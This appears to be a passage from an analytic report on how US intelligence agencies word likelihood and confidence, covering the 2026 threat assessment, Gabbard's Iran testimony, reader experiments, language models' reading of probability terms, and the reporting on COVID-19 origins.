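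0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

ODNI's term for a 34 percent likelihood is "unlikely". The three cases probably aren't independent, because analysts use similar methods to judge them all, but the reader can't tell which meaning the analysts intended. The rest of the sentence adds that the countries have historically pursued pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases and that North Korea still does. That is arguably the most alarming claim in the section, and it has no likelihood term.

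The analysts wrote that advances in dual-use biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats or raise the potential for" accidental releases of pathogens. "Dual-use" means useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes, and the analysts listed bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing. ODNI's probability scale doesn't include "could". The analysts may have used it as Kent used "possible", because nobody could estimate the odds, but they didn't tell readers that they had tried and failed to do so. They also joined two different dangers with "or". Governments guard against attacks with intelligence and policing, and against accidents with laboratory safety rules. The analysts named no actor and set no period, so no future event could show the sentence to be wrong.

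The agencies judge that Moscow "probably will continue to abide by the longstanding norm" against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, unless its conflict with Ukraine shifts significantly. In some ways this is the best of the four sentences. It names a country, makes a prediction that outsiders can check, and identifies a development that would change it. But if "probably" means 55 to 80 percent, the chance that Russia will use such weapons on a large scale is 20 to 45 percent, even without a significant shift in the war. The agencies probably did not mean this, since it would have been the most important finding in the document. More likely, the analysts used "probably" as a general-purpose hedge, much as others have used "moderate confidence", and nobody checked what probability it implied for the opposite outcome. The same problem affects their judgment that North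 Korea "is likely to remain deterred".

The section does not describe its sources. The closest it comes is a remark that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to detect new weapons programs. This admission is useful, but the section does not connect it to any particular judgment. A reader might expect biological programs to be among the hardest to detect, since they can look like ordinary medical research, and would want to know how much that weakens the claim about China, North Korea and Russia.

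### AI in one chapter, biology in another

The agencies discussed AI and biological weapons in separate chapters of the 2026 edition and never connected them. The AI passage mentions the technology's "potential to aid in weapons and systems design", but the surrounding text concerns the defense industry, targeting and uncrewed vehicles. The list of dual-use biotechnologies does not include AI, and the closest item on it is bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyze biological data.

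Gabbard's opening statements to the two committees followed the same pattern. She said that AI would likely accelerate the threat of cyber attacks, and gave the example of an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort data from government, health care and religious organizations. She also told senators that chemical and biological warfare capabilities were advancing and that North Korea maintained its own, but she did not connect either point with AI.

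Readers therefore can't learn from the 2026 edition whether US intelligence agencies think AI models make a biological attack easier. The agencies may have no agreed view, may be keeping their view classified, or may consider other subjects more pressing. Their omission of election interference shows that a missing subject is not necessarily a minor threat. Neither developers who publish their own findings on AI and biology nor their critics can cite the edition as evidence of how high or low the risk is.

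### The judgment on Iran that the president rejected

A president can reject what the agencies tell Congress. At the 2025 hearing, Gabbard testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. That June, the month US forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites, President Trump responded, "She's wrong." Both quotations appear in Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026).

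International inspectors gave the public a partial check on the intelligence agencies' judgment. In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the IAEA had no evidence of Iran building a bomb (Hall and Schneid 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). But Iran had been refusing inspectors access to key sites, so the lack of evidence was less informative than it would have been with full access.

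Gabbard's later position was unclear. When Representative Jimmy Gomez asked her at the House hearing in 2026 whether she still stood by her 2025 testimony, she answered that "context matters" and that she stood by the agencies' assessment, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026).

### The missing paragraph

The Senate Intelligence Committee holds only one public hearing of this kind each year. In 2026 it met on 18 March, when Gabbard appeared with the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the acting head of the National Security Agency (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Open Hearing*, 2026). The war with Iran had begun almost three weeks earlier. The White House had said the campaign was meant to eliminate an "imminent nuclear threat", and on 4 March Trump told congressional leaders, "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've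 had a nuclear weapon." The day before the hearing, Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center under Gabbard, resigned in protest, writing that Iran posed no imminent threat.

Gabbard had sent the committee a written statement the night before, with a short passage on Operation Midnight Hammer, the US strikes of June 2025. She wrote that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program, that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium, and that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were buried and closed with cement. If this was right, it is very hard to see how Iran could have been two weeks from a weapon, unless it already had enough suitable uranium and a way to use it.

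She did not read the passage aloud. Over two days, the agencies and their Director described Iran's position before the war in several ways:

| Where | What it attributed to Iran |
|---|---|
| Written statement to the Senate | No efforts to rebuild enrichment since the 2025 strikes |
| The annual threat assessment | "was intending to try to recover from the devastation" of its nuclear infrastructure |
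| Spoken statement to the Senate, 18 March | "was trying to recover from the severe damage" |
| Answer to Senator Jon Ossoff, 18 March | "maintained the intention to rebuild" and expand enrichment |
| Spoken statement to the House, 19 March | Was trying to recover, and intended to rebuild enrichment |

These versions don't quite contradict each other, because Iran could have intended to enrich uranium again without having started, while repairing other nuclear facilities. But a listener who heard that Iran "was trying to recover" would think the program was recovering, while a reader of the written statement would think it was still buried. None of the five versions includes a likelihood term or confidence level that might help reconcile them.

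Warner asked whether Gabbard had dropped the passage because the president had spoken of an imminent threat. "No, sir," she replied, saying she had skipped parts of her remarks because she saw that "the time was running long." Warner told her she had chosen to leave out the parts that contradicted the president.

Judging by the transcript, Gabbard's explanation is possible but not very convincing. Her statement lasted about 22 minutes, and the missing sentences would have taken less than 20 seconds. She had a chance to restore them the next day, but *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) still omits the passage and includes a new line about Iran's intention to rebuild. However, she did not withdraw the written version, and when Ossoff read its two main claims to her, she confirmed that both were the intelligence community's assessment.

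Gabbard also changed the agencies' wording on subjects where she had no obvious political reason to do so. In the written assessment, the 2026 review of the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada "almost certainly" would increase uncertainty in Latin American economies. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), it "will likely" do so. The wording on why adversaries study US missile defenses likewise changed from "almost certainly" to "probably". Under ODNI's definitions, each change lowers the probability by at least 15 percentage points. This suggests that whoever prepared the spoken text did not treat the likelihood terms as fixed. It also makes careless editing a somewhat more plausible explanation for the differences on Iran, though not for the missing paragraph. Anyone quoting the Director's spoken words may be giving a different probability from the one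 the agencies agreed on.

### Who decides what is "imminent"

Sen. Jon Ossoff pressed Gabbard on whether the agencies had assessed that Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat". She replied that only the president could "determine what is and is not an imminent threat", and that this was not the agencies' responsibility. Ossoff answered that it was "precisely your responsibility", according to the transcript in his office's *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*. He accused her of evading the question because a candid answer would contradict the White House.

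Gabbard's position has some merit. Calling a threat imminent helps justify the use of force, and the decision to use force belongs to elected leaders. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, similarly argued that voters had entrusted such final judgments to the president. Mark Chandler, who teaches intelligence studies at Coastal Carolina University, told Jacobson (2026), in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*, that the agencies should never even suggest policy.

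But Chandler also said that the agencies have a "duty to warn". Stephen Marrin, who directs the intelligence analysis program at James Madison University, went further. He told Jacobson that nobody disputed that Iran was a threat, and that the agencies are "absolutely" responsible for judging how serious and imminent the threat was.

The disagreement is easier to resolve if "imminent" is split into two questions. Analysts can give a probability on the factual question of how soon Iran could have had a weapon and whether it had decided to build one. The president and Congress must decide whether the answer justifies a war. Gabbard could have answered the factual question and left the rest to the president. But in the House the next day, she also declined to tell Gomez whether Iran had been weeks away from a weapon. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, didn't follow her rule, and told senators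 that Iran had "posed an immediate threat".

The exchange about missiles went wrong in a similar way. Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, told Ratcliffe that some analysts believed Iran could have had a working intercontinental missile in as few as six months, and asked whether he agreed. Ratcliffe replied that "if left unimpeded, yes", Iran would have been able to reach the continental United States, but gave no date. The written assessment states that Iran could have used its space-launch vehicles to develop such a missile by 2035 if it decided to. People who watched the hearing without reading the document could have come away thinking of six months rather than nine years.

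### What reporters carried

The war dominated the coverage. *Gabbard, Ratcliffe and Patel testify on worldwide threats in Senate Intelligence hearing* (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026), an Associated Press report, opened with Democrats' questions about it. Roll Call compared the written and spoken statements on Iran in detail and reported that one contradicted the other. Roll Call, Hall and Schneid, and ABC News did not mention biological weapons. The omission is unsurprising three weeks into a war, but readers of those stories would not have learned from them that the agencies had published anything on the subject.

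Wang's article for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, summarizes the assessment itself. It lists cartels, migration, terrorism, AI, quantum computing, armed conflict, space and cyber attacks. It leaves out biological weapons too, and uses none of the assessment's likelihood terms. Omitting those terms is reasonable in a summary of a few paragraphs, especially since more than four in five of the graded judgments carry the same likelihood, so readers learn little from them about which threats are more probable.

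Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) stated the omitted passage as a plain finding in its headline. Reporters often drop the hedges from intelligence judgments, but Gabbard had written this one as fact, without saying how sure the agencies were or how they knew. Hall and Schneid's headline was slightly broader than Gabbard's claim, because it referred to Iran's whole "nuclear program" and her written statement covered only enrichment.

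Reporters did include a confidence level when an official gave them one. Neither the annual threat assessment nor Gabbard's opening statements contain confidence levels, but answering a question in the House, she said the agencies had "high confidence" that they knew where Iran's enriched uranium was. ABC News put the phrase in a subheading.

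## How readers interpret the terms in experiments

The 2026 threat assessment has no key to its likelihood terms, so most readers have to guess what "probably" means. Psychologists have tested how well people guess and how much a key helps.

### Four ways to show the key

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from public US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained one of four ICD 203 terms: "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One warned that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. People then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the reports' authors meant.

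The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. The first group saw only the terms. The second could click a link to ODNI's table of terms and percentages, and the third could hover over a term to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets beside the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues counted how often readers' best estimates fell inside ODNI's range. They also compared each reader's whole range with ODNI's, dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent scored only 60 percent, because that range covers 15 of the 25 points in ODNI's, even though it lies entirely inside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, considered this measure too harsh. They re-analyzed the same data, counting only the share of the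 reader's range that lay inside ODNI's, which gives that reader 100 percent.

| What readers saw | Best estimate in ODNI's range | Overlap, original scoring | Overlap, revised scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 59% | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the table | 64% | 39% | 60% |
| Range in a pop-up | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 82% | 66% | 82% |

Brackets do best on every measure. The link and the pop-up help only a little, partly because people ignored them. Only 47 percent of the group with the link ever clicked on it, and those who did looked up an average of two sentences out of eight. Agencies that explain their terms in an annex, as they did in the 2017 assessment of Russian interference, are relying on readers to look up the definitions, which most of these participants didn't do.

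The group that saw only words did fairly well, which suggests ODNI's bands are close to ordinary usage. But some of the bands are wide, and a reader who thinks "likely" means 56 percent counts as right even if the analyst meant 79. More surprisingly, almost one in five best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. Some people were probably careless, and others may have given their own view of the event when asked for the authors' view.

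Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". In Mandel and Irwin's analysis, 55 percent of best estimates for it fell in ODNI's range, compared with 71 to 77 percent for the other three terms. On average, people put "unlikely" at 29 percent in the sentences and at 22 percent when Wintle and colleagues asked about the word by itself. ODNI's range runs from 20 to 45 percent, so an analyst who writes "unlikely" and means 40 percent will leave a typical reader with a much lower figure. People read the terms at the ends of the scale as less extreme than ODNI does, giving "almost no chance" a higher probability and "almost certainly" a lower one.

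### The climate panel's terms in 24 countries

The largest international test used the UN climate panel's terms. Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Mandel and Irwin report that the numerical ranges readers gave for the terms overlapped with the panel's by 18.5 percent when readers could open a table of the panel's ranges, and by 33.6 percent when the numbers were in the sentence. Readers opened the table only about one time in eight.

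In an earlier survey by Budescu's group, readers took "unlikely" to mean 44 percent on average and "likely" to mean 54 percent. The panel defines these terms as below 33 percent and above 66 percent, so readers missed most of the intended difference between them.

These readers did much worse than Wintle's, probably in part because the panel's ranges overlap. A reader who sees only "likely (>66%)" may assume the range stops where "very likely" begins. In another experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, people's estimates were less bunched around the middle when they saw both ends of the range.

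Politics may also affect how readers interpret the terms. Budescu's group found that people's ideology and beliefs about climate change were related to the numbers they gave. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political views and best estimates, but more than half of their participants were Australian and only 3 percent were American. Politics might still influence how Americans interpret a statement that Russia "probably" helped one of their own presidential candidates, as it seemed to in the climate study.

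### Words, ranges or single numbers

Adding numeric ranges in brackets is an easy improvement, but Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may misunderstand them. In "It is likely (55–80%) that the country will attack", the numbers define the word "likely". A reader could easily take them for the analyst's own range for this attack, which might instead be 75 to 85 percent. Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping words like "likely" and printing only the analyst's range.

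Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment in which 1,202 people recruited online read an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability in words, numbers, or both, using NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. About 40 percent of best estimates fell in the right range when participants saw words alone, compared with 69 percent when they saw numbers, with or without words.

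When readers saw only the words, the median answer for both "likely" and "unlikely" was close to 50 percent. More than a third of these readers answered about 50, and when the researchers excluded them, the medians moved into the right ranges. Many of them probably meant "I don't know". Some may never turn a probability word into a number unless a researcher asks them to. If so, they miss more of the word's meaning than an average can show.

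A range is also hard to calculate with. In one experiment in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, by Mandel, Tran and colleagues, people calculated more accurately with single numbers than with words, but no more accurately with ranges such as ".70 to .80" than with words. This matters when a plot needs several steps to succeed. If each of two independent steps has a 70 percent chance, the chance of both is 49 percent. If each is "likely (55–80%)", the chance of both is between 30 and 64 percent, and few readers will work that out.

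Another option is to keep the words and change the numerical boundaries between them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from how people already use the terms. In one method, the boundary between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" is the probability that people link with both terms equally often. Readers understood these scales better than the official American, British and climate-panel ones.

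A scale based on common usage would help most with probabilities in the middle of the range. Wintle and colleagues point out that average interpretations drift toward 50 percent at the extremes, so such a scale would have no word for a risk of one in a thousand. They suggest reserving some terms for the most extreme probabilities, but readers would still have to be taught what those terms mean.

### Confidence mistaken for probability

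Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments that included confidence levels, with 481 and 624 participants. Forty-one of the participants in the first were working intelligence analysts. Most of the non-analysts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about evenly split. Most people in both groups agreed that numbers were more informative, so some analysts preferred words even though they thought words were less informative.

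The researchers also tested whether people distinguish confidence from likelihood. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 65 percent. If the reader then learns that the analyst's confidence is low, the range of plausible figures should widen, perhaps from 60–70 percent to 45–85 percent, but stay centered near 65. In the experiments, confidence terms shifted people's estimates up or down more than they changed the width of their ranges. Both analysts and non-analysts made this mistake.

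The result supports the worry that readers count weak evidence twice. The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's study did keep confidence separate from probability, but they read plain sentences, while Irwin and Mandel used the labels "low", "moderate" and "high". If the wording explains the difference, an agency that wants readers to understand its confidence should describe the evidence as well as grade it.

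Many people also contradicted themselves. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for a best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" mean, and for the upper and lower limits, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave inconsistent answers, such as a best estimate outside their own limits. The same person may therefore interpret a word differently a few minutes later, which adds to the differences between readers.

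Describing uncertainty in words can make a claim seem less certain than expressing it in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) reports an experiment on public statistics with about 2,300 people. Readers rated a current figure as more uncertain when the text described its uncertainty in words (4.54 on the rating scale) than when it gave numbers (3.70) or mentioned no uncertainty (3.72). Publishers can therefore use numbers to disclose uncertainty without making the figure seem less certain, but readers may overlook the uncertainty.

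### Why "unlikely" can sound like advice

Probability phrases draw attention either to an event happening or to its not happening, a property psychologists call directionality. "Likely" and "possible" point toward the event, while "unlikely" and "doubtful" point away from it. If a friend says there is "some chance" of coming to dinner, the host thinks about setting another place, but if the friend says it is "doubtful," the host thinks about not bothering, even though both phrases may mean 25 percent.

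A phrase's directionality can change decisions even when it doesn't change the perceived probability. In a study that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

Wintle and colleagues suggest that directionality also helps explain why readers disagreed more about negative terms. "Likely" makes people think of reasons why the event would happen, whereas "unlikely" makes them think of it not happening, without suggesting what would happen instead. People also get less practice with unlikely events, because they notice what happens more than what doesn't.

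This is awkward for intelligence agencies, which are supposed to leave policy to others. An analyst who writes that retaliation is "unlikely" seems to be telling the president to go ahead, and one who writes that there is "some chance" of retaliation seems to be urging caution, though neither has made a recommendation. ODNI's approved terms don't prevent this, because every term below "roughly even chance" draws attention to the possibility that the event won't happen. "A 20 percent chance" is less clear as advice, so it better suits an analyst who wants to stay neutral.

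### Credibility after a failed forecast

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how people judge a forecaster once the outcome is known. Earlier experiments had suggested that forecasters who turn out to be wrong lose less credibility if they used numbers. Collins and Mandel asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants were told that they had followed the forecast, learned what the stock did, and then rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and responsibility for the result. A second experiment, with 601 people, used 25% and 75% instead.

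The results were the same both times:

- When the adviser gave a low probability and the stock rose anyway, people judged the adviser more credible for having used a number.
- When the adviser gave a low probability and the stock did not rise, people judged the adviser more credible for having used a word.
- When the adviser gave a high probability, the format made no difference, whether or not the stock rose.

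Directionality accounts for this pattern. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets more blame if the stock rises and more credit if it doesn't. "About a 20% chance" is less clear as advice. "Likely" and "about a 70% chance" both sound like advice to buy. In the second experiment, participants translated "unlikely" as 48 percent on average, but they still found the word clearer as advice than as a probability. Once the researchers controlled for whether the implied advice had been clear and had worked out, the size of the numerical error no longer predicted credibility.

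Analysts sometimes avoid numbers because they fear blame. But Collins and Mandel's results suggest that when a rare event such as an attack does happen, an agency that had called it "unlikely" would lose more trust than one that had said "20 percent". The agency that used the word would also gain more trust each time no attack came, which is what usually happens, so an agency interested only in its reputation could reasonably choose the word. The experiments covered only one forecast from each invented adviser, so they can't show how an agency's reputation changes over many forecasts.

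### How numbers change officials' decisions

In the experiments described earlier, officials were somewhat more cautious about a hostage rescue when probabilities were given as numbers instead of words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) report the full results in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, which shows when this happened. They wrote optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions of three proposals: the rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. The neutral version of the rescue said either that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site or that the chance was "65 percent".

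Among 1,458 people recruited online, numbers lowered support for the proposals on a seven-point scale by 0.75 points in the neutral versions, 0.39 in the pessimistic ones and 0.16 in the optimistic ones, though the drop in the optimistic versions could have been chance. Among the 208 officials, the overall drop was only 0.10 points. If numbers simply made analysts sound more authoritative, they should have raised support for the optimistic proposals and lowered it for the pessimistic ones.

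Among the 199 officials who saw only the neutral rescue, support for waiting for more information averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the difference, since people given numbers reported being, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

The officials who saw a number may have been more cautious because it was lower than what "likely" meant to the others, not because numbers make people cautious in general. Friedman and colleagues translated "likely" as 65 percent, while Wintle's participants took it to mean about 73 to 75 percent. If the officials read the word as Wintle's participants did, those who saw "likely" thought the hostages had a better chance of being there, so they had more reason to act and less to wait. In that case, an analyst who replaced "likely" with "75 percent" might not make anyone more cautious.

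### Who took part

Most of these participants were members of the public answering questions online, and their answers were sometimes poor. In Wintle's data, 13 percent of the answers were missing, and in 190 cases people gave a minimum above their maximum. People who were better with numbers stayed closer to ODNI's ranges, so senior officials might do better than these averages, but the results from the few professionals tested don't show whether they would. Irwin and Mandel's 41 analysts confused confidence with likelihood like everyone else, and the 407 officials in Friedman's study were mostly mid-career officers, not the people who approve raids.

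Participants also read a sentence or a short invented briefing, with nothing at stake and no one to ask. A president can ask the briefer what "likely" means, as the State Department's planning chief asked Kent about "serious possibility". Members of the public can't do this, and they mostly get intelligence judgments from news stories, where the headline may omit the term. Researchers have done little to test how people interpret these reports. An experiment could give people a news report with the original wording, with a bracketed range or with no hedge, and ask them how probable the event is. For now, the figure of 82 percent for brackets describes people who have just read the original sentence, not the wider public.

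### Language models as readers

People now often ask AI models to summarize long documents, so a model may read a likelihood term before any person does. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 probability expressions to numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each and without a key. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

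The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Human readers have long disagreed about that word, which some take to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance. The upward shift may be greater for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues consider the evidence for this only suggestive.

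The models were more coherent than people in one respect. If "likely" and "unlikely" are opposites, the chances assigned to them should add up to about 100 percent. People's averages added up to 85 percent and the models' to about 96. Wintle's readers took "unlikely" to mean a lower chance than ODNI intends, so a model that assigns it a slightly higher chance than they did could be closer to the analyst's meaning. But if a model writes its own summary and uses "unlikely" for a 30 percent chance, a human reader may take it to mean 20 percent.

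Small models were much less reliable. The researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B did worse than if they had always answered "50", which would give an average error of 25 points. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but it sometimes led GPT-5.4 nano to read the scale backwards.

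In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions using words of uncertainty, then fitted a number to each word according to how often the answers containing it were correct. "Very likely" came out at 0.355, against 0.853 for humans. The model's value reflects how well it judged its own answers, so this apparently far bigger difference from people doesn't show how it would read "very likely" in an intelligence report. The same method gave "likely" a value of zero, probably because the model seldom used the word in those answers. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

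Language can also affect how these terms are interpreted. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. For "we doubt", GPT-4's median answer differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts. Newer models may have closed that gap, but reading an American assessment through a translated summary still adds at least one step at which the probability can change.

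None of these three studies tested summaries of intelligence reports. A model summarizing a report could interpret every likelihood term correctly and still leave some out to save space, as reporters do. What it treats as true could also affect how it interprets the terms. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true, and the effect was much larger than in people. A user can paste ODNI's table into the prompt, tell the model to copy each likelihood term exactly, and check the summary against the original, at least when the original is public.

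## How the COVID-19 origins judgments were reported

The experiments on probability words tested how people read a sentence once, but reporters, officials and politicians have been retelling the US judgments on the origins of COVID-19 for years. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. By May, President Trump's budget request stated that several intelligence agencies had "confirmed" a laboratory origin. Some people who retold these judgments misread clear wording. In other cases the agencies' wording was vague, or officials chose which parts of the record to make public.

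The agencies consider two explanations plausible. One is that a person caught SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, from an infected animal. The other is a "laboratory-associated incident", usually involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the first known cases appeared. This term is broader than "lab leak" because, according to ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), it also covers a researcher who catches the virus while sampling animals, possibly far from any laboratory.

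### What each agency judged

President Biden ordered a 90-day review in 2021. ODNI (2021) published the main findings on 27 August and the longer declassified assessment on 29 October. The Energy Department's view reached the public through press leaks in February 2023, and ODNI published a second report that June.

| Date | Who | Most likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Infected animal | Low |
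| August 2021 | One unnamed agency | Laboratory-associated incident | Moderate |
| August 2021 | Three unnamed agencies | No agreed view | None |
| February 2023 | Energy Department | Laboratory incident | Low, according to press reports |
| February 2023 | FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate, according to press reports |
| June 2023 | National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Infected animal | Not given |
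| June 2023 | Energy Department and FBI | Laboratory-associated incident | Not given |
| June 2023 | CIA and one unnamed agency | Unable to determine | None |
| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related, rather than natural | Low |

In 2021 ODNI gave the confidence levels but named no agency except the National Intelligence Council. In 2023 it named the Energy Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the confidence levels, as ProPublica pointed out. To match agencies with confidence levels, readers had to rely on anonymous officials quoted in the press. It is hard to see what secret this protected, since ODNI had published both the names and the levels, though in different years.

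In a 2023 law, Congress called on the agencies to declassify information about possible links between the Wuhan institute and the pandemic. ODNI (2023) responded with a short report and a classified annex, and stated that the report did not address the merits of the two explanations.

The 2021 assessment is more helpful, especially on why most agencies had low confidence. In a two-day exercise, analysts compared the available reporting with both explanations. Most of it was consistent with both, and they judged the rest not credible. Evidence of this kind can't do much to separate two explanations, as the usual rule for updating odds shows:

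odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a laboratory was the source / chance of the evidence if an animal was)

Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations does not change the odds between them. Analysts' conclusions therefore depended heavily on how they weighed the background. Those who favored an animal origin pointed to earlier coronavirus outbreaks that began with animals, and to the many hunters, farmers and merchants who handle wildlife. Those who favored a laboratory-associated incident pointed to the Wuhan Institute of Virology's risky work, its sometimes inadequate safety precautions and the appearance of the first recorded clusters only in Wuhan. ODNI also listed information that could change the agencies' judgments, such as where the earliest patients had worked.

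Readers can't tell from any of the judgments in the table how likely an origin is. "Most likely" only ranks the explanations. If there are just two explanations, one agency could put an animal origin at 52 percent while another put a laboratory incident at 52 percent. The public would see the agencies on opposite sides, although both probabilities are a "roughly even chance" under ICD 203. The public would read the same words if the two agencies were each 90 percent sure of opposite answers.

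Some hedges in the 2021 assessment differ between the summary and the main text. According to the summary, Chinese officials "did not have foreknowledge" of the virus before the outbreak, but according to the main text they "probably did not". The judgment on genetic engineering includes "probably" in the summary but not in the main text. Two reporters could each quote the assessment accurately and give readers different impressions of how sure the agencies were.

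### Overstatements in both directions in 2023

On 26 February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Energy Department had changed its view and had low confidence in its new judgment. PolitiFact traced the reaction in an article republished by Poynter (2023). On 27 February the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that "the Biden administration has finally concluded" that the virus came from a Chinese military laboratory, "where it was created". He later specified that the conclusion was the Energy Department's. Representative Jim Jordan tweeted that the government had "caught up to what Real America knew all along".

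The Journal's wording was clear enough to rule out most of Carlson's account, because it described only one department's view. On the day of his broadcast, the White House said the government had reached no consensus. The agencies had agreed in 2021 that China did not develop the virus as a biological weapon. But the Energy Department's five-page report was still secret, so viewers who doubted Carlson could compare his account only with other people's descriptions of the report.

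On 28 February, FBI Director Christopher Wray told Fox News that the FBI attributed the pandemic to "most likely a potential lab incident". His statement was harder to follow because "most likely" and "potential" express different degrees of certainty, and he did not mention the moderate confidence that the press had reported.

Coverage of the June report made mistakes in both directions. ODNI had written that the agencies had no "direct evidence that a specific research-related incident occurred" involving the institute's staff that could have caused the pandemic. A Reuters story, carried as Rappler's *No direct evidence COVID started in Wuhan lab*, kept the word "direct" and added that the agencies could not rule out a laboratory origin. The World Socialist Web Site's *Official US intelligence report finds no evidence for laboratory origin of SARS-CoV-2* (2023) left the word out. The omission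 makes the finding much broader because it denies that there was circumstantial evidence as well, even though two agencies in the same report considered a laboratory incident the most likely cause.

The Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 origins remain a mystery, declassified report shows* (2023) had a fair headline, but its text understated the minority view. It said the FBI and the Energy Department considered a lab leak "possible", with "low-to-moderate confidence". These two agencies thought a leak was the most likely explanation, while every agency thought it was possible. The newspaper also merged their separate confidence ratings into a range that neither had given. ODNI is partly to blame for the merged range because it had left the ratings out.

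### The CIA's sentence

Near the end of the Biden administration, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asked the agencies to review their data and form a conclusion. William Burns, then the CIA's director, ordered a review there. John Ratcliffe took over as director on 23 January 2025 and released the result two days later. According to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*, the CIA had reanalyzed intelligence it already held and had no new intelligence.

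Based on the available reporting, the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin "is more likely than a natural origin". It adds that both origins remain plausible.

The first sentence of the CIA spokesperson's statement defeats the purpose of ODNI's rule that analysts must keep confidence and likelihood apart. It may not formally break the rule, which applies to analytic products and not to spokespeople's statements. The CIA could also argue that "more likely than" compares two explanations and doesn't express a degree of likelihood, since it is not one of the terms that ODNI's *ICD 203* requires. But in that case, the CIA never told the public how likely it thought a research-related origin was.

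The Council has a weaker excuse for its own wording in 2021, because its assessment was an analytic product. In it, most agencies "assess with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". "Probably" is on ODNI's list of likelihood terms, so this sentence does break the rule.

If the CIA considered only two explanations, its statement implies that the probability of a research-related origin is above 50 percent, which could mean 51 percent or 90. In the statement, the CIA didn't identify a laboratory, explain why its confidence was low, or say what had changed since 2023, when it could not choose an explanation. If the agency meant "likely", it could have written, "A research-related origin is likely (55–80%). Our confidence is low because most of the reporting fits both explanations."

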